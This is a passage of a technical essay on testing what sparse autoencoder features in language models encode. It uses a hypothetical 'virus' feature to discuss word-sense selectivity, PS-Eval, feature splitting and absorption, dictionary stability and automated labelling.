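| 5 | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| 8 | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| 11 | 28.9% | 25.9% |

In dictionaries for another model, Pythia-410M, the share was 19% to 36%, making the overall range 18% to 36%. The wider GPT-2 dictionary had a slightly higher share in four of the five layers. This is some evidence against the explanation that sense-blind features are pairs of concepts the SAE merged for lack of space, because a wider dictionary should have separated many of them.

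Ait Hou and Hwa's count includes any feature that responds alike to two senses of a word, whether or not it also responds to other words. A feature for nouns or for newspaper prose could easily qualify, so the count does not show that these are word-form features, although Ait Hou and Hwa describe them that way. They were more careful with neurons, and separately identified "form detectors", which respond consistently to one word and much less to others. In GPT-2, 67.3% of these form detectors were sense-blind.

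Ait Hou and Hwa's main example of a sense-blind feature is feature 5132 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which was sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "cell". Neuronpedia labels it "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale" and gives its activation density as 47.488%. Ait Hou and Hwa reasonably conclude that a feature active on almost half of all tokens cannot have such a narrow meaning. They also conclude that it encodes lexical form, but the 232 words have no form in common, and a feature that detected the word "foot" should be inactive on "church".

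Chance could account for a count as high as 232. With ten sentences per sense, a feature whose activation had nothing to do with word sense would still have an index below 0.5 for about 70% of words, or roughly 290 of the 407 if it were active often enough for all of them to count. The count of 232 suggests that feature 5132 does not generally track word sense, but it is little evidence of what the feature does track.

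Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, examined other very common features, those active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. Some tracked a token's distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence. Others were related to parts of speech or to the model's uncertainty about the next token. Any of these could seem to ignore differences in meaning for hundreds of words. Feature 5132 may be one of them, but its public record isn't enough to tell. Neuronpedia stores no example passages for it, and its promoted tokens, such as "actionDate" and "Merit", have no evident theme.

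### Probing, ablation and editing

Ait Hou and Hwa also tested whether sense-selective and sense-blind neurons play different roles in GPT-2. They trained simple classifiers to identify a word's sense from each of these groups and from a group of random neurons. The classifiers were right 91.1% of the time with sense-selective neurons, 68.9% with random neurons and 41.9% with sense-blind neurons, which is near chance. The word itself could be identified about 85% of the time from any of the three groups. Sense-blind neurons therefore carry information about the word, but apparently no more than random neurons do.

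A second test, on 20 words, gave a less clear result. Classifiers identified the sense with 89.8% accuracy from the most selective neurons and 83.6% from the sense-blind ones. The classifiers may have achieved some of this accuracy by guessing the more common sense. Neurons may also distinguish two senses in combination even when each barely does so alone. Similarly, a virus feature with a low index could contribute to a distinction that no single feature makes.

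Ait Hou and Hwa tested the neurons' effects by replacing their activations with average values and measuring the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. They did this for 53 words, with 142 neurons in each group.

| Neurons replaced | Selective for sense A | Selective for sense B | Sense-blind | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change on sense A | +0.55 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.64 |
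| Change on sense B | −0.10 | +2.62 | +0.17 | −0.32 |
| Difference | 0.66 | 2.52 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Removing sense-selective neurons had an effect that was, on average, 6.6 times as specific to one sense as that of removing sense-blind neurons. The evidence is fairly strong for sense B but weak for sense A, because removing random neurons changed the perplexity for sense A more (0.64) than removing the selective ones did (0.55). A related measure, the total change in the model's predictions, was three to five times larger for selective neurons in models with up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times larger in models with 12 or 13 billion.

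They also used ROME, a method that changes a model's factual associations by editing its weights, to alter the prediction for one sense of a word without altering the other. The edits scored 0.519 for selectivity when applied to all neurons, 0.540 when limited to sense-selective neurons and 0.512 when limited to sense-blind ones. The improvement from 0.519 to 0.540 was statistically significant but small. So steering with a sense-blind virus feature may well affect text about both kinds of virus, whatever the reason for its sense-blindness.

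Word form seems to be represented in a small part of the model's activations. For 62 words, Ait Hou and Hwa subtracted the average activation for a word's synonyms from the average for the word itself, then found the main directions of these differences. Removing 20 such directions reduced the lexical contribution ratio from 0.65 to 0.41 in GPT-2 and from 0.59 to 0.29 in Pythia-1B. Removing similar directions could test whether a virus feature still responds to "virus" without them. A changed response would be hard to interpret, though, because the SAE's input would be unlike the vectors it was trained on.

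Ait Hou and Hwa acknowledge that genuine superposition exists, that the ablation effects are small, and that most of their methods need text with sense labels. Adjusting a standard polysemanticity score for word form reclassified 10.4% of GPT-2's apparently polysemantic neurons on average across layers, which they consider a conservative estimate.

### PS-Eval

Minegishi and colleagues developed a test called PS-Eval, which evaluates a whole dictionary instead of a single feature. It has 1,112 pairs of sentences. The target word has the same meaning in both sentences of half the pairs and different meanings in the rest. For example, "space" refers to outer space in a sentence about astronauts and to a gap in "The space between his teeth".

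After each sentence, Minegishi and colleagues add "The [target word] means", such as "The space means", and read the features at the target word's second occurrence. By then the model has seen the full context, which avoids the problem with "The bank was steep and muddy". They find the feature with the highest activation for each sentence in the pair and classify the result as follows.

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
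|---|---|---|
| Same top feature | true positive | false positive |
| Different top features | false negative | true negative |

Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs that have the same top feature, and specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs that have different top features. Precision is the share of pairs with the same top feature that also have the same meaning. The F1 score combines precision and recall.

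A published dictionary for GPT-2 small had a recall of 0.94 but a specificity of only 0.38, meaning that the same feature ranked highest for 62% of the pairs with different meanings. A dictionary for the larger Gemma 2 2B model did worse, with a specificity of 0.30 and an overall accuracy of 0.52, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Minegishi and colleagues also compared three functions that an SAE can use to decide which features are active. ReLU had the best F1 score (0.76), followed by JumpReLU (0.67 at best), which sets activations below a threshold to zero, and TopK (0.66 at best), which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations. They conclude that methods designed to improve the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity do not necessarily separate meanings better.

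This ranking depends heavily on the choice of score. An SAE that had the same top feature on every pair would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 score of 0.67. That F1 score equals the best JumpReLU score and is higher than TopK's, even though such an SAE would never distinguish two meanings. The best TopK version had a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.62, which imply that it separated about 73% of the different-meaning pairs. The scores for ReLU imply only about 53%. TopK may be the better choice for an investigator who wants a dictionary that separates the two kinds of virus.

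Widening the dictionary from 8 to 64 times as many features as the model had dimensions raised accuracy from 0.60 to 0.67, but accuracy fell slightly at 128 times. Specificity began to improve around the sixth layer, which agrees with Ait Hou and Hwa's finding that word form matters less in deeper layers.

Dictionaries for attention-head outputs had higher specificity but a lower F1 score than those for other components. Minegishi and colleagues take this as evidence that attention helps to distinguish a word's meanings, which is plausible because the meaning has to come from the surrounding words. But high specificity can also come from unstable features. They point out that an SAE that activated at random would have a specificity of almost 1.

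Different top features do not always reflect different meanings. In one PS-Eval sentence, "ball" means a formal dance. The top feature for it promotes "oons", "istics" and "oon", which would complete "balloons", "ballistics" and "balloon", so it looks like a word-form feature. The pair still counts as a success because a different feature ranked first for the other "ball", the kind that rolls into a pocket. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the top feature may have nothing to do with the word's meaning. PS-Eval also ignores every feature below the top one, so a virus feature that ranked second would not affect the score.

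### Why sense-blindness is not enough

Finding that a virus feature responds equally to both senses of "virus" does little to identify what it encodes. A word-form feature, an infection feature and an evenly balanced combination of two concepts would all respond this way. Of the first four hypotheses, only the one-domain hypothesis predicts a high sense selectivity index.

Word form was a reasonable guess for many of the words in Ait Hou and Hwa's study because they chose very different senses. The average similarity between a word's two senses was 0.16, on a scale where identical senses score 1. The same guess is less safe for "virus", whose two senses have much more in common.

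However, their similarity measure may miss relationships like this one. It depends on how close two senses are in a hierarchy of categories, so the senses of "virus" could also receive a low score, since a computer virus is a kind of program and a biological virus is a kind of infectious agent. Some of the 407 words may have metaphorically related senses too, such as the foot of a person and the foot of a hill, but the study has no separate results for them. Temerko, Garcia and Gamallo (2025), in *A Continuous Approach to Metaphorically Motivated Regular Polysemy in Language Models*, note that research on large language models has largely neglected systematic patterns of related senses.

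Settling the question requires testing the feature on other words. "Pathogen" and "worm" have the shared meaning without the word "virus". "Fracture" and "firewall" belong to the same two domains but have neither the shared meaning nor the word.

Ma and colleagues used a similar approach on features that seemed to represent reasoning because they were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature into text without any reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the features. For the remaining features, a language model wrote passages that activated them but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased real reasoning in ways that made them inactive. None of the features met their criteria for representing reasoning.

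The paraphrase test works just as well for "virus". An investigator can take a passage that activates the feature, rewrite it to describe the same infection without the word, and check whether the feature stays active. The insertion test is less useful because adding "virus" to a recipe introduces the idea of infection, whereas adding "wait" doesn't introduce any reasoning. An infection feature might therefore respond to the insertion just as a word-form feature would.

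### A worked virus test

The activations in this example are invented. The investigator writes five short medical contexts and five computing ones, such as "The nurse read the report on the patient. The" and "The technician read the report on the laptop. The". Each medical context is followed by "virus", "pathogen" or "fracture", and each computing context by "virus", "worm" or "firewall". Within a domain, the text before these target words is identical, so any difference in activation must come from the target word.

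Suppose the feature's activations on "virus" are 8, 7, 9, 6 and 8 in the medical contexts and 7, 8, 6, 8 and 7 in the computing ones. The averages are 7.6 and 7.2. The squared deviations from these averages add up to 5.2 and 2.8. Dividing their total by 8 (ten readings minus two averages) gives a pooled variance of 1, so the pooled standard deviation is also 1. The index is therefore

$$\text{SSI} = \frac{|7.6 - 7.2|}{1} = 0.4$$

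This is below 0.5, so the feature counts as sense-blind. But with only five readings per sense, the true index could plausibly be as high as 1.6. A hundred contexts per domain would reduce the margin of error to about 0.3.

The investigator should report the averages as well as the index. A feature with averages of 9.5 and 7 and a standard deviation of 1 would have an index of 2.5 and count as sense-selective, even though it responds strongly to both kinds of virus.

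The next table shows average activations that would be typical under each of four hypotheses. The two-concepts column assumes the concepts are medicine and computer security.

| Target word | Word form | Self-spreading infection | Two unrelated concepts | One domain (disease) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "virus", medical | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| "virus", computing | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| "pathogen" | 0.1 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
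| "worm" | 0.1 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| "fracture" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 6.1 | 0.4 |
| "firewall" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Sense selectivity index | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| Word contrast | 7.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Meaning contrast | 0.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 | 3.8 |

The word contrast is the feature's average response to "virus" minus its average for "pathogen" and "worm", and measures how much the response depends on the word. The meaning contrast is the average for "pathogen" and "worm" minus the average for "fracture" and "firewall", and measures how much the response depends on infection.

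The index identifies the one-domain feature but gives the same value for the other three, which the contrasts separate. The word-form feature has a high word contrast and no meaning contrast, while the infection feature has the reverse. The feature that combines two concepts has low values for both contrasts because it responds to all the words in both domains.

To detect a feature that combines narrower concepts, such as malware and disease, the investigator could add "diabetes", a disease that does not spread, and "trojan", a type of malware that does not copy itself. An infection feature should respond weakly to both. A feature that combines only infectious disease and self-copying malware would still pass, so the test also needs the chain of bank failures. The investigator should also include "poison" to check for a threat feature.

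Real results may well fall between the values in the columns. For example, if the averages are 7.4 for "virus", 3.9 for "pathogen" and "worm", and 0.4 for "fracture" and "firewall", both contrasts are 3.5. The feature might encode infection and respond most to "virus" because that is the most typical word for infection, or it might respond partly to the word and partly to the meaning. A description that avoids the usual nouns, such as "a program that copies itself from one laptop to the next", could help distinguish these explanations. If the feature encodes infection, the description should activate it strongly.

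Each cell of the test should also contain several words, because with only "pathogen" and "worm", an unusual response to one of them could decide the result. Because "worm" is itself ambiguous, the investigator can also check whether an infection feature responds to it in a sentence about laptops but not in one about gardening.

### Controls

The sentence frame (the fixed words around the target) can affect the result. "The virus means" sounds like the start of a definition, where a model may represent a word differently than in ordinary use. The investigator should repeat the test with at least two frames and check that the pattern stays the same. Using a neutral word such as "chair" in place of the target will show how much of the activation comes from the frame and context alone. The context should not contain "infected", "spread" or "host", because the model can carry their meaning forward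 to the target.

Token position could also affect the readings, so an investigator can place the same test sentence after 10, 50 and 200 tokens of neutral text and see whether they change. Sun and colleagues classified a feature as tracking position if its strength had a rank correlation above 0.4, positive or negative, with distance from the start of the text or from the last full stop or line break. Position is unlikely to explain features as rare as the thirteen that Neuronpedia labels as being about viruses, malware or infection, each of which is active on at most 0.4% of tokens. Using only singular nouns as targets also prevents differences in part of speech from affecting the comparison.

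Tokenization, the way a model divides text into tokens, can make a feature seem more selective than it is. "Virus", "virus" and "viruses" are often different tokens, and a feature that responds to one may not respond to the others, so the test should include all three. The tokenizer may also split less common words like "pathogen" into several tokens. Minegishi and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing words that are single tokens in GPT-2 small, while Ait Hou and Hwa used the last token of each word.

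For a virus feature, it would be safer to take the highest activation across the target word and the next token or two, in case the feature activates slightly late. The same words must then follow every target word. The investigator should also examine the same number of tokens for each item, because a longer span is more likely to contain a high activation by chance.

Translation can show whether the feature depends on the English spelling. French, German and Spanish also use the spelling "virus", so a feature that detects the word form could respond in those languages too. Chinese (病毒) and Greek (ιός) are better choices because each has a single word for both kinds of virus and writes it in a different script. If the feature responds to these words in both domains, it is not just detecting the English spelling. It could still be a combination of two concepts, so the investigator should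 translate the whole set of words, including "fracture" and "firewall".

The two characters in the Chinese word for "virus" mean "disease" and "poison", so a disease feature might respond to the word even in a sentence about laptops. A lack of response in another language is also weak evidence if the model handles that language poorly, as GPT-2 small probably does.

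## Checking whether the concept survives a change of dictionary

All the tests so far examine a virus feature from a single dictionary. If researchers train another sparse autoencoder, with a different width or different starting weights, on the same model, the new dictionary may contain a similar feature, several narrower ones or nothing comparable. A broad virus feature that appears in only one dictionary may result more from that autoencoder's training than from how the model represents viruses.

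### Why broad features split

A wider dictionary often replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the cause with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger dictionary might have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations, although the network's basic concepts are the six colours and shapes.

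Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a simple model of this trade-off. Each occurrence of a concept adds 1 to the loss if the dictionary has no feature for it, and only the sparsity penalty λ if it has one. A dictionary with room for N features therefore has the lowest loss when it covers the N most common concepts.

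We can apply the same calculation to viruses, using invented numbers. Suppose biological viruses occur on 30 tokens per million and computer viruses on 10. The model represents a biological virus as an infection direction plus a medicine direction, and a computer virus as the same infection direction plus a computing direction. The three directions are at right angles to each other, each with strength 1, and λ is 0.1. The dictionary already has features for medicine and computing because those subjects are common.

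With a general infection feature, each virus token activates two features, one for infection and one for the token's domain. Their total activation is 2, which adds 0.2 to the loss. With two specific features, each token activates only one, which points halfway between infection and the token's domain. This lowers the total activation to 1.41 and the added loss to 0.14. But the specific version needs one more feature, so the dictionary has to leave out another concept. The table gives the loss per million tokens when that concept is fairly common, as in a narrow dictionary, and when it is rare, as in a wide one.

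| | One infection feature | Two specific features |
|---|---|---|
| Virus tokens | 8.0 | 5.7 |
| Other concept, 20 per million (narrow dictionary) | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Total, narrow dictionary | 10.0 | 25.7 |
| Other concept, 1 per million (wide dictionary) | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Total, wide dictionary | 8.1 | 6.7 |

The general feature gives a lower loss in the narrow dictionary, and the specific ones do in the wide one. The losses are equal when the other concept occurs 2.6 times per million tokens. Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary becomes more likely than not to include a concept when the concept's frequency is roughly one divided by the number of features in use. By that rule, the infection feature would split at about 380,000 features. Raising λ to 0.3 would move the split to about 100,000. The number of virus features can thus change with the width and the penalty even if the model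 stays the same.

Real features overlap, so this calculation is only a rough guide. Ait Hou and Hwa found that a wider GPT-2 dictionary often had a slightly higher share of sense-blind features, which also suggests that extra width does not reliably separate the senses of a word. Some of the extra features may not correspond to extra concepts. Michaud and colleagues show that an autoencoder can lower its loss by using many slightly different features to cover one common concept that varies continuously. In one of their simulations, a dictionary of 100 million features captured only 3 million concepts, though they leave open whether real dictionaries behave this way.

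### The immunology features of Claude 3 Sonnet

Finding separate features for two senses of a word does not prove that a broad feature has split. Templeton and colleagues mapped the features closest to an immunology feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from March 2024, using dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. One cluster on the map covers people with weakened immune systems. Features for specific diseases such as colds and flu are on one side of it, followed by features for immune responses and the organs involved in them. Features for antibodies are on the other side, followed by features for techniques such as vaccination.

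The map also includes the separate cluster for legal and social immunity. But Templeton and colleagues do not report a single feature in the smallest dictionary that covers both this sense and the biological one, so the map does not show whether the two senses ever shared a feature. Their San Francisco features are much better evidence of splitting, because they multiply as the dictionary gets larger. The larger dictionaries also have a group of earthquake features with no related feature nearby in the smallest dictionary, so some narrow features are new rather than split from a broader one.

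The same uncertainty applies to separate features for malware and disease, such as the possible pair in layer 10 of Gemma-2-27B. An investigator would need a narrower dictionary for the same layer to check whether it has one broad feature in place of the two.

### Gaps left by feature absorption

A wider dictionary may also keep the general feature, but feature absorption can leave it inactive on some examples of the concept. Suppose that infection also occurs on 5 tokens per million in text about bank failures and rumours. Dropping the infection feature would now leave those tokens with no feature for infection. In the wide dictionary from the table, the choice with the lowest training loss is to keep the infection feature and add a specific feature for biological viruses, the most common case. The infection feature would then be active on computer viruses and bank failures but inactive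 on influenza. An investigator who tested it only on medical and computing text would probably call it a malware feature.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named absorption in *A is for Absorption* and studied it through spelling, where it is always clear which tokens belong to a concept. In a layer-3 dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510 seemed to respond to tokens that start with "s" but was inactive on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", was active instead.

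To find out whether feature 1085 had taken over, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise tokens that start with "s". Feature 1085's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But its activation on "short" was about five times as strong as feature 6510's on other words, so it contributed a similar amount of information about the first letter. Ablating feature 1085 greatly weakened the model's ability to name that letter. After the researchers removed the part of its direction that matched the probe, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

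They also reproduced absorption in a toy model with four concepts and a dictionary of four features. One concept occurred in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one of the rare concepts occurred only alongside the common one, the common concept's feature became inactive on those inputs. The rare concept's feature still detected only the rare concept, but its decoder direction included both concepts. This mismatch between encoder and decoder may be a sign of absorption in real dictionaries.

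Ordinary splitting is easier to deal with than absorption, which leaves exceptions that are hard to predict from the feature's label. For example, another Gemma dictionary has one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L", and together they cover the letter well.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it excludes cases where several features take over together or the general feature is only weakened. They measured absorption only in spelling features, so the rate for a concept like infection could be quite different. The cause should still apply, since every biological virus is also an instance of infection.

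For a virus feature, an investigator could train a probe to separate passages about infection from other passages in the same domains, then examine the infection passages that the probe identifies correctly but on which the feature is inactive. Ablating the other active features one at a time would show whether one of them carries the missing information. Finding one that does would be stronger evidence of absorption than finding a disease feature that is active on the same text. The test has to use a fairly early layer. In Gemma-2-2B it stopped working after layer 17, because by then the model had copied the information to later tokens.

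### Is there a correct dictionary?

Some researchers have hoped that a large enough dictionary would reveal a model's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of features that cannot be divided further. They tested whether dictionaries find such a set, using eight for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and two for Gemma-2-2B.

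The first method, stitching, inserts features from a wider dictionary into a narrower one. If the reconstruction improves, the inserted feature added information that the narrower dictionary lacked, and if it gets worse, the feature duplicated something already there. In GPT-2, features whose highest cosine similarity with any feature in the narrower dictionary was below 0.7 tended to add information. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) had low similarity to everything in the smallest, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure".

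Other features in wide dictionaries resembled several narrow-dictionary features, as a "blue square" feature would resemble both "blue" and "square". To break these down, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features. It described each direction as a combination of about four parts, chosen from 2,304. The parts for an Albert Einstein feature included scientists, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

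A meta-SAE could test whether separate malware and disease features have a part in common, but that part might not represent infection. The parts of the Einstein feature included words starting with a capital "E", and those of the Android operating system feature included Californian cities. Two virus features could similarly share a part for the letters "vir". The meta-SAE could also miss a common part, since the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

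Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about wide dictionaries. They prove that if a model builds its activity from a fixed set of basic concepts, and the sparsity setting is suitable, wider dictionaries should recover more of those concepts, starting with the most common. They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of about 4,000 features had matches at all five larger widths. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features.

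The theory also predicts that a broad feature lost to splitting will return in a still wider dictionary. Peng and colleagues found cases of this in three hierarchies: prefixes, geography and species. If the same holds for language models, a broad virus feature that disappears at one width might reappear at a larger one.

These results conflict with those of Leask and colleagues less than they seem to, because common concepts could persist across widths even if many rarer features are blends. The remaining disagreement is whether the blends are a lasting effect of the sparsity penalty or would be replaced by basic concepts in a wider dictionary with the right settings. Peng and colleagues' evidence comes from only two embedding models, so the question is still open for a virus feature in a language model.

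### Agreement across seeds and training data

A dictionary also changes with the random seed that sets the autoencoder's starting weights, not just with its width. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only that seed. They matched the features of the two dictionaries one-to-one to maximize total similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7.

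By this standard, two dictionaries with about 32,000 features for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each were absent from the other eight.

Agreement was lower in wider dictionaries and higher after longer training. It was also higher for ReLU autoencoders than for TopK ones. Shared features had better labels on average, but some unshared ones had labels that predicted their activity well. A virus feature missing from a second dictionary could therefore still represent something real in the model. Finding it in several independently trained dictionaries would be more informative than failing to find it in one.

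The amount of training data also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference dictionaries trained on 500 million. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's standard rose from 2.2% at 5 million tokens to 28.9% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with far less data, so a good reconstruction score is not evidence that individual features are stable.

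A much larger share of features, 66.6% at 5 million tokens and 83.5% at 50 million, had the same partner under the encoder and decoder comparisons, regardless of the cosine. But a feature and its partner could respond to very different things. For example, a feature for medical topics such as cancer was matched with one for mathematical expressions and code, at an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6. An investigator who took the closest match to a virus feature as its counterpart, without comparing what the two respond to, could likewise pair it with a feature for something else.

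In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the paired features have the same index number in both dictionaries. This suggests that the runs started from the same random weights. If so, runs with different seeds would probably agree even less.

Two dictionaries can capture the same information even when their features show low agreement. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that features that change with the seed carry little information for reconstruction and cluster in small groups of dimensions that are reproducible. One dictionary might therefore describe viruses with one feature for infection and one for the difference between computing and medicine, while another uses one for malware and one for disease. If both pairs cover the same two dimensions, the model's activity gives no reason to prefer either description.

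### Dictionaries that keep general and specific features

Some newer autoencoders are designed to keep general features from disappearing. A Matryoshka autoencoder divides its features into nested groups, each containing the smaller ones, and is trained so that every group can reconstruct the activations on its own. A general feature in a small group therefore has to stay active on its specific instances, because that group doesn't include the features that might absorb them.

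Ghosh and colleagues used five groups containing 1/32, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 17/32 of the features. In a dictionary of 65,536 features, the first four groups would together have 30,720. With the invented virus frequencies and the rule of thumb from Templeton and colleagues, a dictionary would need about 25,000 features to include an infection feature and about 33,000 to include a separate one for biological viruses. The infection feature would fall within the first four groups and the biological one in the fifth. With different frequencies, both could fall in the same group, and the nesting would not protect the general feature.

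*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds the hierarchy into the autoencoder itself. Each general feature has its own small autoencoder with 16 or 64 specific features. At most one of these can be active at a time, and only when the general feature is active. An activation for "corgi" is thus the sum of a part for "dog" and a part for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The loss includes a separate term, with a weight of 0.1, for how well the general features reconstruct the activations on their own, so that they do more than switch on the specific ones.

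Muchane and colleagues trained this design on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, computed from Wikipedia articles in several languages. It reconstructed the activations better than a standard autoencoder at each size they tested. In one example, a general feature for marriage has specific features for divorce, engagement and marriage itself.

A hierarchical dictionary might have a general infection feature with malware and disease features beneath it. This would be some evidence for a shared concept, but the design produces a hierarchy whether or not the model has one. The strongest examples for the marriage family include a proposed tie-up involving Oracle and the place name Bridal Falls. The first is metaphorical, and the second may be included because of the word "bridal". An infection family could likewise contain passages linked by the concept, by metaphor or by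 the word "virus".

### Comparing a virus feature across dictionaries

An investigator can combine these methods as follows:

1. Fix the set of texts before looking at any other dictionary. It should include the controlled sentences with "virus", "pathogen", "worm", "fracture" and "firewall", the passages about bank failures and poison, and a balanced sample from both domains. Record the original feature's activation on each text.
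2. Choose dictionaries that differ from the original in one respect at a time: a narrower and a wider one, at least two with new seeds, and one from each neighbouring layer.
3. In each dictionary, list the ten or so features closest to the original by encoder and decoder cosine, and add those most active on the virus texts. A one-to-one match would find at most one of the features produced by a split.
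4. Compare the activations of these features with the original's on the whole set of texts. For a split, check whether the narrower features together cover everything the original responded to.
5. Where the closest feature is unexpectedly inactive, test for absorption.

Public dictionaries may not have been trained from independent seeds. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, the team's collection for Gemma 2, started from the same seed. Agreement between those dictionaries could therefore be misleadingly high, so an investigator would have to train new ones with different seeds. Comparisons between layers should rely mainly on activations, since the model may represent a concept along a different direction in each layer.

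Within a layer, cosine similarity is a useful first filter. Leask and colleagues found that for pairs of GPT-2 features with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine accounted for 87% of the variation in how similar their activations were. Cosines can also help interpret a split. The next table gives these cosines for the invented case, in which both kinds of virus share an infection direction, and for a broad feature that merges two unrelated directions.

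| Pair of features | Shared infection direction | Two unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|
| Broad feature and disease feature | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Broad feature and malware feature | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Disease feature and malware feature | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The broad feature is equally close to both narrow features whether it represents one concept or two unrelated ones, so only the similarity between the narrow features distinguishes the two explanations. High similarity could also come from the shared word "virus" or from a general similarity between technical subjects. The investigator should therefore compare it with the similarity between features that respond to "fracture" and "firewall", and check whether both narrow features respond to infections described without the word "virus".

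If another dictionary splits the feature into one that responds to malware and one that responds to disease, the model's activity must distinguish the two. The original feature was not necessarily polysemantic, though, because a broad concept with recognisable subtypes can split in the same way. A feature that doesn't split may still combine two concepts that the dictionary is too narrow to separate. A feature that persists across dictionary widths and random seeds is unlikely to be an accident of training, but it could still be a detector for the word "virus".

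## Writing an explanation and finding out whether it is wrong

A label for a virus feature is a hypothesis about which text activates the feature. Researchers usually have one language model write the labels and another score them. This procedure favours short descriptions of the most common examples, so a label can get a high score while leaving out one of the two kinds of virus.

### How a language model writes a label

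In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe a widely used pipeline, which they released as a software library called Delphi. They ran about ten million tokens of web text through a model and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then gave 40 activating passages of 32 tokens each to Llama 3.1 70B. They put the activating tokens in angle brackets and listed their activation strengths after each passage.

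The model's instructions were to describe briefly what the passages had in common, without listing several possible interpretations. It could leave out uninformative examples. These instructions are sensible for many features but awkward for a virus feature. If 36 of the 40 passages are about influenza and four are about malware, the model may treat the four as uninformative and write "viral infections". It may also choose a phrase vague enough to fit all 40, such as "harmful agents". The rule against lists discourages "computer viruses or biological viruses", which would at least record both domains.

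The choice of passages also affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on the strongest activations were concise but often too specific, while labels based on the whole range were sometimes too vague. For one feature that was active on text about food, the label written from its strongest examples correctly described the topic and had a detection score of 0.89. The label written from a wider sample described prepositions, articles and words for quantity, and scored 0.54.

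### How detection, fuzzing and simulation work

In detection, a scorer model reads the label and five passages in random order, then predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. The marked tokens activate the feature in some passages but not in others.

Researchers often summarise the scorer's answers as balanced accuracy:

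$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating texts accepted}}{\text{all activating texts}} + \frac{\text{inactive texts rejected}}{\text{all inactive texts}}\right)$$

The first fraction is the label's recall. Averaging the two fractions matters when the groups differ in size. In an early version of its detection test, EleutherAI, the research group that developed Delphi, used 50 activating passages and 20 inactive ones. A scorer that accepted every passage would have been right 71% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would have been 50%.

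Simulation is an older and more expensive method. The scorer predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted activations *â* and the real ones *a*:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

In one of Paulo and colleagues' comparisons, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while random labels scored 0.51 on both. The two scores can differ widely for a single label. A label about linking verbs, for a feature of Gemma 2 9B, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scorer recognised marked verbs like "is" but could not identify which sentences activated the feature.

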